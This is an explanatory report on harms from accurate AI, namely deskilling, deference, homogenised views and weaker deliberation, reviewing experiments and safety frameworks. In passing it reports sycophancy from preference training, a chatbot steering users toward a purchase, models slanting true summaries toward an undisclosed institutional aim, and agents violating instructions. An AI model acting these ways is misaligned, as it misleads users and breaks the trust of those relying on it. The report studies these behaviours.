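# Harms from helpful and accurate AI: lost skills, borrowed judgement and narrowing views

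## What it means for accurate AI to do harm

Most of the harm people fear from artificial intelligence comes from *harmful outputs*, single responses or actions that are themselves false, dangerous, abusive or manipulative, such as a wrong medical answer or instructions for a weapon. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, found that AI companies and technical researchers put most of their safety work into such outputs and very little into how heavy reliance on AI affects people. Writers in philosophy, psychology, law and the social sciences have begun to study those effects. They worry that some losses could remain even if an AI is correct, honest and does what its user asks. People might forget skills or never learn them. They might adopt the AI's judgements as their own, come to think and write alike, stop adding to shared knowledge, and stop arguing things out with one another.

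Suppose someone working on a page of fraction problems asks an AI assistant for the first twelve answers, and all twelve are correct. Without the assistant, she then does worse on the thirteenth problem than if she had worked through the first twelve herself. Checking the twelve answers would not reveal this harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found this drop in performance, on average, in randomised experiments where the assistant had the correct solutions in advance.

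### The correctness test

We can separate her case from the more familiar ones by asking whether the harm would remain if every output behind it were true, honest and asked for. We call this the *correctness test*, and a harm passes if the answer is yes.

Hallucination, the confident production of wrong or invented content, is clearly not a harm of accurate AI. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025) describe a passenger who asked Air Canada's chatbot about special discounts. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the money back after flying. If it had given him the correct rule, he would have had no complaint.

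*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and it comes partly from training. Developers collect people's ratings of an AI's answers and use them to train a *preference model*, a separate model that predicts how those people would rate new answers. The AI then learns to give answers that score highly, which will include agreeing with the user if the raters liked agreement. A user who is told that a weak business plan is brilliant is harmed by a false answer, so sycophancy fails the test too.

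*Automation bias* means following a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, so it cannot occur when the output is correct. The underlying habit of not checking can persist when outputs are correct, but it then has a different effect, so this report calls it deference (discussed below).

Manipulation fails the honesty condition because it depends on an intent to move people by means they would object to if they saw them. The condition that the user asked for the output excludes another group of cases. Li and colleagues mention users who reported that ChatGPT steered them towards buying a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such episodes to hallucination. Whatever the cause, they fail this condition because the user never asked for the product or the link, even if both were real.

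Li and colleagues come closest to the correctness test with what they call the accuracy paradox, the idea that regulators who pursue accuracy alone can leave other harms untouched or make them worse. But not all the harms they list pass the test. One of their main concerns is that people trust a more accurate system more and stop checking its answers, so the rare mistake does more damage. Even one or two wrong answers in a thousand would trouble a lawyer or a doctor. This problem is serious, but it still depends on a mistake. Their concerns about opinions converging and critical skills fading do pass the test, because both can happen when every answer is correct.

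The test sets errors aside to isolate a cause, but real AI systems still err often. A user may get a wrong answer and lose some skill in the same afternoon, and each problem makes the other worse, since a person who can no longer do the work is less able to catch the error. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the related point that people can safely lose a narrow skill to a tool that is reliably right, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not yet reliable across all the skills they might displace. Setting errors aside is useful in practice because better accuracy will reduce the harms that fail the test but will not by itself reduce those that pass. It may even increase them, because people have more reason to hand work to a tool that gets it right.

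Accurate AI may do harm through lost skill, deference, homogenisation, depleted shared knowledge and unused deliberation. For each, someone has to show that the loss happens and that it is a harm, not just a convenience that people chose. Anthropic, in its guidance for its own model Claude, treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, as with someone who wants a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it.

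### Who bears the loss

*Cognitive offloading* is handing a mental task to a tool or another person, such as using a shopping list instead of memory. It usually does no harm, but it can harm the user when the task was also practice. *Deskilling* is the decline of an ability a person already had, because she no longer uses it. *Non-acquisition* is never gaining the ability, because a tool did the work that would have taught it. An accountant who stops reconciling ledgers by hand risks deskilling. Her trainee, who has never reconciled one, risks non-acquisition, and he may not notice what he lacks because he has no earlier ability of his own to compare with.

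*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), which classifies the risks of AI agents at work, similarly distinguishes errors from the gradual loss of skills. Erroneous actions are the largest category, at 30.6 per cent of its scenarios. Deskilling is a separate risk that is slow and largely invisible, and it arises when AI assists workers rather than replacing them, an arrangement usually thought safe. The paper counts scenarios rather than incidents, so its figures are weak evidence of how often either harm occurs.

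*Deference* is adopting a belief or a decision because an adviser gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. A person can ask for advice without deferring to it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) distinguish asking a chatbot for background from delegation, in which a person uses the AI's recommendation in a decision that matters with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or less thought than she would otherwise have given it. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common delegation is. Most studies record what people intend to do or report doing, and few observe them deciding.

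What a user stands to lose through all of this is some of her *autonomy*, the capacity to govern one's life by values and reasons that are one's own. It has three components:

- Authenticity: her values and motives are really hers, and not the product of manipulation or deception.
- Agency: she has the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on her choices.
- Competence: she can understand her situation, plan and regulate herself. The other two rest on this.

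Losing a skill clearly reduces a person's competence, and it also reduces her agency once there are things she can do only with the tool. The effect of deference is less clear because it depends on what makes a motive authentic. If only manipulation and deception make a motive inauthentic, then an honest adviser can't damage her authenticity, however closely she follows it. Deference could then reduce her autonomy only indirectly, because she weighs reasons less often and gets worse at it. On a more demanding view, a conviction isn't fully hers until she has some understanding of why she holds it, so deference reduces her autonomy immediately. Much of the disagreement about reliable advisers depends on which of these views people hold.

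Some losses show up only across many users, not in any one person's conversations. One is *homogenisation*, a fall in the differences between people's writing, ideas, opinions or ways of reasoning. Slater's *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up* gives an example from philosophy. Chatbots tend to repeat the widespread reading of John Stuart Mill on which everyone ought always to do whatever has the best consequences. Scholars dispute this reading, because Mill also accepted that some admirable acts are nobody's duty. If the common reading is right, a student who gets it from a chatbot has learned something true. But if every student gets it there and treats it as settled, fewer of them will try out rival readings, and the field as a whole will lose variety. Slater thinks the rival readings are worth having even when they turn out wrong.

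In decisions, this takes the form of *algorithmic monoculture*, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or ranking. If every employer in a town screens applicants with one model, they all reject an applicant with a low score, though one of them might have given her a chance if they had judged separately. This can happen even when the model ranks applicants better than any single employer would. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that sameness harms minorities, partly by amplifying existing bias, and harms everyone else as well. Amplified bias counts as a harmful output, but unusual ways of thinking and speaking would be lost even without it.

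The population also shares a stock of knowledge that someone has to maintain. When a programmer posts a question on a public forum, the answer stays there for the next person. If she asks a chatbot instead, she gets an equally good answer, but the next person finds nothing. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit to others that a person doesn't take into account when making a choice. Li and colleagues describe the same pattern at Wikipedia, where volunteers wrote the material that AI systems draw on, and people who use those systems have less reason to add to it.

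**The political community.** *Deliberation* is weighing reasons before deciding, alone or with others. Suppose a town is voting on whether to close its high street to cars, and each resident asks an AI, gets a fair and well-informed answer, and votes. The result may well be good, but no shopkeeper has had to explain her fears to a cyclist, and nobody has had to make a case to someone who might reject it. Citizens lose practice in reasoning together. They may also lose a reason to accept a vote that goes against them, which is that the other side heard them out. This loss is different from homogenisation, because the residents could get different answers and disagree sharply without ever deliberating.

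### True statements that steer the reader

An answer can contain only true statements and still push the reader one way through the order of its facts, which ones it mentions only in passing and the adjectives it attaches to numbers. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured this in twelve language-model configurations. The researchers wrote 160 decision scenarios in fields from finance to law, each with three facts in favour of the option on offer and three against it. Every model wrote two short summaries of each scenario for the person deciding, one under neutral instructions and one under instructions that named a role and an institution's aim, such as raising enrolment, but did not ask the model to deceive.

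With the aim in place, the models still included 98.5 per cent of the unfavourable facts, against 99.6 per cent under neutral instructions. The larger changes were in order and wording. When the researchers paired each favourable fact with each unfavourable one, the favourable fact came first about 11 percentage points more often, and the wording shifted towards the institution's aim in all twelve configurations. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". Most models showed hardly any distortion in the legal scenarios. The study's scenarios were invented, and another AI model did the scoring, with human spot checks. The main scores describe the texts, so they don't settle how far a real borrower or student would be swayed. Still, a fact-checker would have passed nearly all of these summaries. People write this way too. According to *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential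 public messages, most misleading ones work by means such as omission, exaggeration and unsupported inference rather than outright fabrication.

Harm from the way an AI selects true facts fails the correctness test if somebody's undisclosed aim shaped the selection. The reader wanted help with a decision and got a sales pitch, which breaks the honesty condition even if each sentence is true. But every answer has to leave something out. Even when the AI has no such aim, puts the facts in a sensible order and states what it omitted, the reader will still find some considerations more vivid than others. Harm from this remaining influence passes the test. The influence is trivial in one conversation, but it becomes a form of homogenisation when millions of readers get the same sensible order.

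Asking whether disclosure would fix the problem is a workable way to distinguish a deliberate slant from the choices that any fair summary must make. A borrower who learns that the lender wanted more sign-ups can discount the summary. But telling a reader that a fair summary had to start with something gives them no bias to correct for. The test is inconclusive for slants that are left over from an AI's training data and that nobody chose or has noticed.

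### Questions of value

The truth condition is easy to apply to fractions, but it is much less clear what it requires when someone asks whether to leave a marriage or how to vote. Even small questions can raise this difficulty. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes a hypothetical newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot which grocery store to go to and is told Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and slowly becomes, in other people's eyes and then in their own, one of the "posh" set, though their own convictions might have led them to the cheaper ALDI. If the newcomer had asked for a nearby shop with good prices and good quality, anyone could have checked the answer. But they asked only which shop to go to, so the chatbot's reply also decided what makes a shop the right one.

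Even if questions of value have no accurate answers, a weaker test can still apply to them. The facts in the answer must be true, and the answer must make clear where the facts stop and a ranking of values begins. Answering only "Waitrose" fails this test. In an example from Li and colleagues, an AI always explains equality through measurable gaps in income, education or representation. It would also fail, though less visibly, because every figure could be right while the explanation left out the ideal that people argue over. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno see this as a general hazard, since users can mistake value-laden advice for neutral information and absorb priorities that came from a developer's training choices.

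Now suppose that questions of value do have right answers and that the AI reliably gives them, openly labelled as judgements of value. Someone who adopts them on its word alone holds correct values that she can't explain, defend or revise when her circumstances change. That hardly matters for a drug dose, but many people would say it matters a great deal for the question of how to live. A person who cares only about acting rightly could reply that she has lost nothing. So deference can pass the test whether or not there are truths about value. It is also especially hard to observe on questions of value, because researchers usually detect over-reliance by catching people as they follow a wrong answer, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that life choices and ethical judgements lack clear benchmarks for a correct one.

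## How these risks differ from harmful outputs, and what safety testing covers

Like most research on over-reliance, most safety testing depends on finding something wrong in what a model produces.

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, and an AI assistant correctly reconciles every ledger for a trainee accountant, who never learns to do it himself.

| | The dangerous dose | The correct ledgers |
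|---|---|---|
| Responses | One bad response | Thousands of good ones |
| Culprit | The developer, or the clinic that installed the chatbot | Nobody obvious, since the firm, the trainee and the developer all acted reasonably |
| User's attitude | The patient never wanted this | The trainee likes the tool |
| Timing | Damage within hours | Damage that builds over years |
| Where it shows | In one patient | Mostly across the profession, once few accountants can check a ledger unaided |

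These contrasts are typical, but each has exceptions. A hiring model that favours men produces harmful outputs, yet each rejection may look reasonable, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many applicants. Users can also like a harmful output, such as a chatbot's praise for a bad business plan. And accurate AI can cause harm quickly, as it did for the person working through fraction problems.

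People also disagree about whether anyone is to blame when accurate AI causes harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risk, who could revise their answers between rounds after seeing the group's. One participant blamed firms that buy a model and ignore known ways to reduce overreliance. Another held the user primarily responsible for the loss of human agency. For nearly all the risks in the survey, the panel as a whole assigned most responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. One expert's reason was that developers choose things like default settings. That reasoning seems to extend to accurate AI, since a developer decides whether a homework assistant starts with a hint or with the answer.

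So the correctness test is still necessary to separate the two groups of harm. The features in the table help explain why people notice one group more easily than the other.

### The argument that testing misses these harms

The argument has three premises:

1. Safety tests score single outputs or dangerous capabilities.
2. The harms of accurate AI are properties of repeated or widespread use, so no single output contains them.
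3. User ratings, which might have caught what the tests miss, don't penalise these harms.

If all three are true, a model could pass every test and please every user while those users lost skills or came to think alike. That doesn't mean this is happening. Test results would be the same whether the harm was large or zero, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, mostly from studies of people.

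### What developers and researchers test

The leading developers publish *frontier safety frameworks*, documents that describe how they will evaluate and control their most advanced models. Most use if-then commitments. For example, if a model turns out to give novices real help in making a biological weapon, the developer will tighten its security and monitor use more closely.

At the end of 2025, the frameworks of twelve developers all covered malicious use, with weapons and cyberattacks the most common concerns. OpenAI's listed biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with AI that does AI research autonomously, and kept cyber operations under assessment. Google, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 included manipulation, and Nvidia also included unlawful discrimination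 at scale. Cohere had a heading for harm in ordinary, non-malicious use, but its examples were discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, which are both faulty outputs. None of the twelve frameworks listed loss of skills, deference or homogenisation as a risk. Developers revise these documents often, and the revisions during 2025 added manipulation, misalignment (an AI acting against its developers' or users' goals) and AI that copies itself.

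Deskilling would be hard to fit into an if-then commitment. Such a commitment needs a level of capability that triggers a response, but deskilling doesn't begin at any particular level. An assistant that solves fractions perfectly can help one student learn and replace the practice another student needs. The trigger would have to be an effect on users, which a developer can't detect by examining the model alone.

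Still, developers write these frameworks mainly for severe risks, so it isn't surprising that slower harms are missing. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched a wider set of documents, the technical reports and model descriptions that seven leading developers in the United States and China released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a topic as considered even if a document only discussed it. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, and weapons and cybersecurity gained attention in the last two years. Deskilling, addiction and effects on human cognition received far less attention.

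They found an even larger gap in research. The leading technical conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 of them on AI safety. Ten concerned cognitive or mental health, and none concerned deskilling. The search matched keywords in titles and abstracts, so it would have missed papers that studied the same problem under another name. Psychologists and education researchers also tend to publish elsewhere. But even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be under one per cent of all the papers published at these conferences.

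Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the gap, though they acknowledge that these rest heavily on their own perception. Companies have to obey laws on discrimination and illegal content, and they have a commercial interest in products that people trust and feel comfortable using. Academics tend to follow the industry's research agenda. Researchers also prefer problems where they can expect progress, and some harms are easier to see. The last reason seems especially important here, because a classifier can find a slur in the text, but finding a lost skill requires following a person across many conversations and then testing her without the tool.

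Few safety researchers run studies with human participants. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, describes such studies as rare in the published literature compared with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and simulations in which a language model stands in for the user. Respondents agreed that research on people is valuable and blamed its scarcity mostly on a lack of time, money and participants, though technical researchers also tended to value it less. The survey recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, so it may not represent the whole field.

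Bo and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without such studies. Researchers in explainable AI built methods for showing users why a model had reached its answer, assuming this would help people and models work together. When others tested the idea on people, they found that explanations could make users rely on the model too much and make worse decisions, which nobody could have learned by inspecting the explanations.

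The first premise has exceptions. Bo and colleagues mention recent large experiments on emotional reliance and on sycophancy, and randomised trials of AI's effects on beliefs and performance are becoming more common, though they remain expensive. Some researchers have begun to build benchmarks of human agency (discussed below). Tests for bias already score many outputs together, because no single output would reveal bias.

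So the premise describes most current practice, but testing can go further. A developer could measure one source of homogenisation now by collecting thousands of a model's answers to the same open question and checking how much they differ. This wouldn't require human participants, but finding out whether readers' own views converged would. Deskilling is harder to test for because it is a loss of ability in the user.

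### Whether the harm lies in repeated or widespread use

The second premise is clearly true of harms that only a population can suffer. Philosophy loses nothing if one student takes the common reading of Mill from a chatbot. One unposted forum question, or one resident who asks an AI how to vote, causes no collective harm either.

It is less accurate for harms to a single user. Full deskilling takes a long time, but a short experiment can detect an early sign of it, as the one with fraction problems did. Deference is an even clearer exception, because someone who ends her marriage on an AI's word alone has handed over one of the biggest decisions of her life in one conversation. On the more demanding view of authenticity, that is already a complete loss of autonomy, even if she never uses the chatbot again.

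Testers can also learn something from single responses even when the harm builds up over many of them. A safety inspector can report a missing guard on a machine without waiting for an accident. Similarly, a tester could record whether an assistant gives away the answer when a student has asked to learn, or whether it states a value judgement as though it were a fact. These scores would measure risk factors rather than harm, and they would be of little use until studies of people had shown that these factors lead to harm.

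### What user ratings can pick up

According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, developers' alignment work aims to make AI helpful, harmless and truthful. A correct answer to each of the fraction problems does well on all three, if "harmless" refers to the answer's content.

Ratings from users are unlikely to correct this. A user typically rates an answer soon after she gets it, before she has had to manage without the tool. If the loss falls on someone else, such as the next visitor to a forum, that person doesn't rate the answer. Bo and colleagues observe that training on human ratings treats people as a training signal instead of the subject of research. The developer learns which answer a person preferred but not how it affected her afterwards. Users' ratings of disempowering conversations, discussed below, provide more direct evidence on this point.

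The premise isn't true of every possible rating. A student preparing for an exam might mark an assistant down for solving a problem when she wanted a hint. Developers could ask for ratings a month later, or pay raters to penalise answers that do a learner's work for her. These ratings could detect some losses to the user, but they would still miss most losses to other people.

A high rating is also ambiguous, because the user may have failed to notice a harm or there may have been none.

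### Where risk catalogues put these harms

Missing from the tests doesn't mean missing from the lists of known risks. The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) brings together 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 categories. Three of these include harms of accurate AI, mixed with other things:

- **Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1)** includes compromised autonomy and weaker social ties. It also includes emotional dependence, criminals who exploit a user's trust, and people who use AI inappropriately in a medical emergency.
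- **Loss of human agency and autonomy (5.2)** is the closest match. It covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may become "cognitively enfeebled", as well as AI systems that make decisions in ways that reduce human control.
- **Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort (6.3)** includes the homogenisation of culture and a lower regard for human skill, alongside disruption to creative industries and to economies that depend on human work.

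MIT has no separate category for the depletion of shared knowledge or for people deliberating less. The closest is the loss of "consensus reality", but MIT defines that in terms of AI-generated misinformation, so it wouldn't cover these losses in a town whose residents all received fair and accurate answers.

Saeri and colleagues used these 24 categories in their Delphi study, which ran from September to November 2025. Experts judged severity only for the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Every expert also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns.

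Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the difference. Risks outside a person's own field may seem more striking, or the experts may have cared about things that the severity scale didn't measure. The second explanation has some support, because the scale covered ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not the loss of skill or judgement. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the severity levels may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change. Slow harms also have little time to appear within a five-year horizon.

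The ranking is also a poor measure of harm from accurate AI because its overreliance category combines harm from false output with harm from correct output. One expert supported a severity rating for overreliance by pointing to lawyers who had filed court documents containing invented material. We therefore can't tell from the category's rank how severe the experts thought overreliance on a *correct* AI would be.

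The experts took the loss of human agency seriously. Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in it, and only two categories attracted more. They gave it, like every other risk in the survey, a more than five per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical safeguards in place. But the survey's scale has no area for loss of agency, so it is unclear what a catastrophic loss would look like, and this figure deserves little weight.

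The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) also recognises some of these harms. The panel warns that training on consolidated data could homogenise knowledge and culture by favouring dominant languages and perspectives. In its summary, it says policymakers should avoid displacing expertise or creating psychological dependency as they expand access to AI in education and mental health. However, these warnings appear in a passage on governance. The summary's section on risks covers problems such as sexual deepfakes, cyberattacks, misleading content and loss of control. That section also includes harm to democratic deliberation, but the panel attributes it to misleading content, which is a problem of bad output.

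### The case for the present priorities

There are good reasons to put harmful outputs and dangerous capabilities first. The Delphi panel estimated that, without new safeguards, there was a 21.5 per cent chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe by 2030, and a 21 per cent chance for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel thought practical, cost-effective measures would lower both figures to about 12 per cent, among the largest reductions for any risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that the highest figures also had the most room to fall, so these may not be the easiest risks to reduce. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. But even if the true chances were a tenth as large, they would justify a great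 deal of work.

Some of these dangers have already hurt people. The United Nations panel reports that sycophantic chatbots have been linked to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and that criminals have used AI in cyberattacks. It also sees growing evidence that AI agents, which act on their own towards a goal, violate their instructions. By contrast, nobody yet knows how common it is for people to delegate to an accurate AI.

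Another argument for the present order is that a million deaths cannot be undone, whereas an accountant who has forgotten how to reconcile a ledger can usually learn again. This argument weakens as more people lose a skill, because a trainee can only learn from someone who still has it. One Delphi participant argued that overreliance "evolves silently" and becomes extremely difficult to reverse once institutions depend on it. The United Nations panel says that by the time policymakers have good evidence of a risk, it may be too late to act on it, and this general dilemma applies here too.

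These considerations justify putting other dangers first, but not leaving the harms of accurate AI almost unstudied. Research on lost skills needs psychologists, teachers and classrooms, so it competes with research on biological weapons mainly for money and for the attention of the people who decide what to test. It may also help with the dangers that come first, because developers rely partly on human oversight to catch dangerous outputs, and lost skills weaken that oversight.

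## Loss of skill, and skill never acquired

Researchers who study AI and skill measure at least three different things, and people often quote a result about one as if it were about another. For the trainee accountant with the reliable assistant, *performance with the tool* is the share of ledgers he reconciles correctly with the assistant on. His *unaided ability* is the share he could reconcile correctly with it off. His *learning* is the change in his unaided ability over time. The assistant might raise his performance to 100 per cent on the first morning without changing his unaided ability.

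Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, express learning as a rate. If Q(t) is a person's score at time t on a test without AI, then her rate of change between two tests is

(Q(t₂) − Q(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁)

A negative result means her unaided ability is falling, however good her work looks with the tool. Di Santi and Florida have tried this measure only in a computer simulation, so it provides a clear definition but no evidence about real people.

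They treat a rate of zero or more as a sign that ability is safe. That works for an experienced accountant but is too lenient for a trainee. Suppose a trainee scores 40 per cent unaided in January and again in June, while a colleague who trained without the assistant goes from 40 to 70. The trainee's rate is zero, yet he is 30 points behind where he could have been. Comparing him with his earlier self can't detect this non-acquisition, so researchers need a comparison group that learned without the tool, preferably one chosen at random. A before-and-after comparison can show deskilling, although other things may have changed in the meantime.

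Someone who gains an ability with AI and loses it without the AI isn't necessarily worse off than before. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants with no technical background who used AI for data science. Their new abilities disappeared when they no longer had the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to an exoskeleton. If the consultants couldn't do the work before, they lost no existing skill, and the AI harmed them only if they would otherwise have learned to do it.

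### How correct help can cost a skill

The simplest explanation is missed practice, which was a problem even before chatbots. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites Beane's study of robotic surgery, where the expert surgeon controlled the procedure from the console and needed the trainees less. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, though nobody had taught the trainees anything false.

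People who can ask an AI have little reason to practise remembering, and trying to recall something usually strengthens the memory more than rereading it does. Reading a finished answer may also leave shallower knowledge than putting one together. Yao reports that Melumad and Yun found that people who learned from a language model's summaries gained shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, because the model had done the synthesis for them. Stadler and colleagues had some students research a question with ChatGPT and others with a search engine. The ChatGPT group reported putting in about 35 per cent less effort of the kind that helps people understand a topic, and the quality of their work was lower.

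AI may also make people give up sooner, and Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Someone used to getting answers in seconds may start to feel that ordinary work takes too long, which makes the next request for help more tempting. And someone who never struggles through a problem doesn't find out that she could have solved it. If this is right, the damage could spread much further than missed practice at a single skill such as fractions, because lower persistence could make a person worse at anything difficult. The experiments didn't test these two proposed explanations separately.

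Finally, people may mistake following a clear explanation for being able to produce it themselves, and so stop practising too early. It's unclear how often this happens. When Shen and Tamkin asked programmers to rate their own learning after a task, those who had used AI gave lower ratings than those who hadn't, so the AI users seem to have had some idea of what they had missed.

### An assistant that already had the answers

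Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of correct help, because in two of their three experiments they gave the assistant every solution in advance.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 354 people in the United States through an online research platform and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Everyone received 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57 per cent of them and the control group solved 74 per cent.

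The AI group also skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, against 11 per cent in the control group. Pay didn't depend on the answers and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so Liu and colleagues interpret a skip as giving up. Skipping explains only some of the gap in solved problems. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved about 71 per cent and the control group about 83 per cent.

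However, this experiment had a selection problem, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure everyone left could do basic fractions. People in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying, while the control group had to solve the problems themselves. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions to begin with.

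The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by starting with three easy problems that everyone did without help. The researchers used those problems to decide whom to exclude, and the two groups then lost similar shares, about 12 and 13 per cent. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples and removed it before the final test, so that both groups lost an aid. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the test problems and the control group 77 per cent, so the gap shrank to 6 percentage points. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping (10 per cent against 7) was not. Six points is the better estimate of the effect on fractions, and the evidence on giving up is weaker than the first experiment suggested.

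Liu and colleagues then asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | n/a | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the comparison isn't randomised. It can't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is safe, though that may be true. For example, the people who ignored the assistant practised without AI, just as the control group did, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. The AI can hardly have caused that difference. Either these 37 people were more able or more determined than average, or they were lucky. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less interested from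 the start. All the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems, and those who asked for answers later fell 11 points below their own starting score while the control group stayed level. This fits a real effect of the AI, but three easy problems are a crude measure of ability and a poor guide to who will keep trying once the problems get hard.

Another reason to be cautious about the fraction experiments is that, in both, one of the three final problems exactly repeated an earlier one. People in the control group had already worked through that problem, unlike anyone who had copied the answer. Missing that practice is a real loss, but a third of the test could have measured memory of one particular problem rather than skill with fractions.

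The third experiment tested reading in 201 participants. They read pairs of short texts from practice materials for the SAT, an American university entrance test, and chose how one writer would respond to the other. One group answered five questions with GPT-5 and a control group answered them without it. Both groups then answered three more without AI. The AI group got 76 per cent of the last three right, and the control group 89 per cent. The AI group skipped 8 per cent and the control group 1 per cent, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. The result held when the researchers dropped the two lowest scorers from the AI group to make the groups equal in size.

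In the reading experiment, the assistant could see the texts, questions and answer options, but Liu and colleagues don't describe giving it the solutions, so GPT-5 may have made an occasional mistake. The result supports the idea that the effect isn't limited to arithmetic, but only the two fraction experiments clearly pass the correctness test.

All three experiments took about a quarter of an hour and tested people immediately after they lost access to the AI. Some of the loss might come from annoyance at no longer having a convenient tool, and might be gone the next day. The adults had also presumably learned fractions at school, so they missed a chance to refresh an old skill, which is a milder harm than losing it or never acquiring it.

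### A term of school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with students who were still learning the material. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the semester's mathematics curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

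The researchers divided the students into three groups for the practice problems. One had only textbooks and class notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, whose only instruction was to act as a mathematics tutor. The third had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*. All the students then took an exam without AI.

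Compared with textbooks alone, GPT Base raised grades on the practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered grades on the exam by 17 per cent. The practice grades alone would have made the chatbot look like a great success. GPT Tutor also raised practice grades, and its students did about as well on the exam as those who had only textbooks. The trial shows that a tutor with safeguards can avoid the harm, but it doesn't show that such a tutor teaches better than a book.

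The result for GPT Base doesn't clearly pass the correctness test. GPT-4, the model behind both chatbots, often made mistakes in mathematics in 2023, so some students may have done badly in the exam because they had practised wrong methods. GPT Tutor had the teachers' input to help it avoid such mistakes. The two chatbots may therefore have differed in reliability as well as in how much of the answer they gave away, and we can't tell from the trial how much each difference affected the exam results.

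### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin tested more directly whether AI keeps people from acquiring a skill. They recruited 52 programmers who used the language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several processes at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio as quickly as possible. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a full, correct solution to either task on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

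The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without, but its chart shows the second figure as about 65. The gap is therefore between 15 and 17 percentage points. The evidence that a gap exists is fairly strong for such a small study (p = 0.01), but its true size could easily be quite different from this estimate.

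The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could have been chance. The time saved was small partly because several people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them. The AI group missed those errors because the assistant's code worked. This is a clear example of correct help removing the experience that teaches a skill.

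Shen and Tamkin also used screen recordings to identify six ways of using the assistant. Programmers who delegated the coding, from the start or gradually, scored below 40 per cent on average, as did those who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the group without AI. Two people let the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and averaged 86 per cent.

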